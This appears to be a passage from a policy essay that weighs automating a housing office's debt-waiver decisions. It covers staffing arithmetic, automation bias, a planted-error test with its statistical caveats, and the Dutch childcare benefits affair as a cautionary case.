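About 8,400 of the requests are straightforward. Suppose the office publishes a rule that cancels any debt under 500 euros if the tenant has no savings, and refuses any tenant whose savings are more than ten times the debt. Software can apply this rule without human help, because nobody has to interpret "unreasonable" and tenants can check the result themselves. The other 3,600 requests need judgment, including the one from the tenant who owes 1,400 euros and supports his mother.

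If all six officials stay, they have 150 minutes per file. In that time, an official could read the tenant's letter, ring him about his mother's rent and talk the case over with a colleague. If the office dismisses four of them, the other two have 3,000 hours between them, or 50 minutes per file.

Fifty minutes per difficult file is probably much less than officials spent before, even though their average across all files was 45. They presumably spent less time on plain files. If a plain file took 15 minutes, the 8,400 plain files took 2,100 hours, which left 6,900 hours for the difficult ones, or 115 minutes each. Dismissing four officials would then cut the time for a tenant like ours from 115 minutes to 50. On the same assumption, the office could dismiss one official without reducing the tenant's time, since the remaining five would have 125 minutes per difficult file. If it dismissed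 two, the remaining four would have only 100.

So automation gives officials more time to deliberate only if the office keeps nearly all its officials. A council that approves the software to free officials for difficult cases should set the number of officials in the same decision.

Some files will look plain when they are not. A tenant may have savings because she is about to pay for her son's wheelchair. The office can let anyone refused under the rule ask an official to review the file. If 400 tenants a year do so, six officials will have 4,000 files and 135 minutes for each.

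### When the system recommends

Now suppose the office buys a system that recommends a decision on each of the 3,600 difficult files, and that 5 per cent of its recommendations are wrong. A recommendation counts as wrong if a panel of experienced officials from other towns would decide differently after reading the whole file. The panel can make mistakes too, and its members may disagree about close cases, so the office should treat the figure as an estimate.

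Five per cent of the 3,600 recommendations, or 180, are wrong. If officials override 2 per cent of recommendations, they override 72. Even if every override corrects a mistake, 108 wrong decisions stand. If officials picked the 72 at random, about 245 tenants would get the wrong decision, compared with 180 if officials had approved every recommendation.

Extra time alone may not improve on this, so the office has to find out whether it matters when officials see the recommendation.

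### A test with planted errors

The office mixes 400 invented files, each with a wrong recommendation, in with the real ones. In 200 of them, officials must write down their own view before the recommendation appears. In the other 200, they see the recommendation as soon as they open the file. Suppose they catch 120 errors in the first group and 70 in the second, or 60 per cent against 35 per cent.

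The difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200), or about 4.8 points. The standard error measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the office repeated the test. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 15.5 to 34.5 points, so the advantage of writing first seems unlikely to be due to chance.

But this formula treats the 400 files as independent evidence, as if a different person had read each one, when only six officials read them. An official who reads every letter to the end will catch most of the errors in her pile, so her sixtieth file adds little to what the first fifty-nine showed. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *m* is the number of files per official and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same official. Suppose three officials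 wrote first and the other three saw the recommendation first, with about 67 files each. Even if *ρ* is only 0.05, the standard error roughly doubles, to 10 points. The interval also has to be wider because there are so few officials in each group, and it now runs from about −3 to 53. That range includes zero, so the difference may have arisen only because the careful officials happened to be in the same group.

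A better test would have every official use both methods, with a random draw choosing the method for each file, so that her general carefulness affected both groups of files equally. The office could then work out the difference for each of the six officials. If the order made no difference, all six would do better when writing first only about once in 64 such tests. Even then, officials who get used to forming a view first may go on doing so when they don't have to, and the test would understate the benefit.

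If the catch rates carried over to real files, officials who wrote first would catch 108 of the 180 wrong recommendations each year, compared with 63 for those who saw the recommendation first. However, officials who have committed themselves to a view in writing may also stick to it when the system is right. If writing first led them to overturn an additional 1.3 per cent of the 3,420 sound recommendations, those mistakes would cancel out the 45 extra catches. A test that plants only errors cannot detect this effect. The office could measure it by asking the panel to reread every real file in which an official overrode the system, without telling the panel which method the official had used.

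### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Neither test covers the rule for plain files. If that rule were too harsh, it could do far more damage than one careless official. A strict law did much of the harm in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which people often cite as an example of harm by algorithm.

The Netherlands paid parents an advance towards childcare and usually checked their claims later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, describes the tax administration's "all or nothing" approach. If a parent had left part of her own contribution unpaid, or a signature was missing, officials reclaimed the whole year's allowance, even though she had already spent it on childcare. The poorest parents received the largest allowances, so they owed the most. If officials thought a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence, they refused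 her a personal repayment plan. She then had to repay everything in 24 monthly instalments, and could lose her car or her home if she failed.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, reports that some families had to repay about 30,000 euros for a single year. According to its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), officials judged about 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence between 2012 and 2019, and 94 per cent of these judgments appeared to be unjustified.

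The government had a chance to prevent this in 2004, when the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause that would let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that a service with so many payments to make "should operate like a machine". Parliament passed the law with only a narrow clause about the assets test. Even so, the law did not clearly require the all-or-nothing approach. In 2009 the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, called that approach arguable but recommended assessing each case individually. The tax administration chose the strict reading, and the highest administrative court upheld it until October 2019.

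From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax administration used the risk model to choose which new or changed applications staff should check by hand, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch House of Representatives. The model learned from past applications and used dozens of indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, held in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) that using this indicator between March 2016 and October 2018 was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the finance minister 2.75 million euros for this and two other ways the benefits service had handled nationality data. A later letter to the Tweede Kamer reported that the model had disproportionately selected single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality.

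An invented example helps separate the two harms. Suppose an applicant without Dutch nationality has a 4 per cent chance of a manual check, and a Dutch applicant 2 per cent. In both groups, one check in ten finds a mistake worth 300 euros in a 9,000-euro allowance. The table shows the average amount each applicant would repay.

| | State reclaims the whole allowance | State reclaims only the mistake |
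|---|---|---|
| Applicant without Dutch nationality | €36 | €1.20 |
| Dutch applicant | €18 | €0.60 |

These averages are small because most people never face a check, but under the strict law an unlucky family owes 9,000 euros. A milder law would have removed nearly all of this loss, but one group would still have faced twice as many checks as the other. A fair model would have ended that inequality, but families would still have owed 9,000 euros for a 300-euro mistake. The table also leaves out a harm the model did. Treating someone as a suspect partly because of her nationality wrongs her even if the check finds nothing.

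The dates support this separation. The court had upheld full recovery in December 2012, months before the model came into use. The tax administration also stopped the allowances of whole groups of parents because it suspected their childcare provider, before anyone had investigated the individual families. Signals from staff could start such an investigation. In the best-known case, the investigators found no fraud.

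None of this shows that the model's share of the harm was small. The House of Representatives had excluded risk profiles from the first inquiry, and the model probably exposed some families to the strict law who would otherwise have escaped it. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the House's report of a second inquiry, found that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also found that the use of data had violated people's rights to privacy and equal treatment.

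The affair is also a warning about human oversight. People checked the applications that the model selected, but an official who found a missing signature and believed the mother was honest had little power to act on that belief. Our housing official is better placed because, under her office's policy, she considers whether repayment would be unreasonable. Being able to cancel part of a debt would help her further.

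The second inquiry also bears on staffing. Dutch governments had made the benefits service and similar bodies cut their costs, believing this would do no harm, but the quality of service fell. The tax administration also received 25 million euros for extra checks on condition that it recovered the sum each year by reducing incorrect payments, which gave it an incentive to find more of them. The housing office would have a similar incentive to refuse waivers if it expected the money saved by refusals to pay for its software.

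### The office's choice

The office should keep all six officials and use the rule to decide the straightforward files. An official should be available to anyone who is refused under the rule. For the difficult files, the software should gather the facts and link each one to its source. The official should write down her view and her reasons before she sees a recommendation, and she should be free to cancel part of a debt. The office should compare refusals by nationality at least once a year, and it should not set a savings target.

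Under this design, an official reads our tenant's letter and writes that she would cancel 700 euros and let him repay the rest at 50 euros a month. The system then recommends refusal and lists "no dependants". Because she has just written about his mother, she is likely to notice the mistake.

The strongest argument against this design is its cost. If an official costs 50,000 euros a year, dismissing four of the six would save 200,000 euros, enough to cancel 142 debts of 1,400 euros. Six officials who wrote first would catch about 108 wrong recommendations, and some of those would be for undeserved waivers. So even if the two remaining officials caught nothing, the money could help more tenants than the checking does.

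This argument would be hard to answer if the council spent the savings on tenants, but councils seldom commit to this, and the Dutch cuts came with a worse service. The argument also depends on treating tenants as interchangeable. Cancelling a stranger's debt does nothing for a man the office wrongly refused. He can still ask why he was refused, and nobody will have had time to work out the reasons. These replies justify paying something for officials' time, but they do not show that six is the right number.

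If the council cannot afford six officials, it should stop checking recommended waivers before it cuts the time spent on recommended refusals, because a refused tenant has the stronger claim to an official's attention. If the system recommends refusal in half of the 3,600 files, three officials could spend 150 minutes on each of those. The office would lose some money through undeserved waivers. It would also have to mix in some files with recommended waivers, because otherwise officials would know that the system had recommended refusal in every file they received.

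The office should drop the requirement to write first if the panel finds that it leads officials to overturn at least as many additional sound recommendations as wrong ones. It would be more serious if the panel reread a random sample of final decisions, without knowing who or what had made them, and found that officials were wrong in clearly more than 5 per cent of files even when they had 150 minutes for each. Tenants would then get better decisions from the system alone. In that case, the office should let recommended waivers take effect automatically, with no official able to block them. When the system recommended a refusal, an official would still have to read the file and explain any refusal to the tenant, but could change the recommendation only in the tenant's favour.
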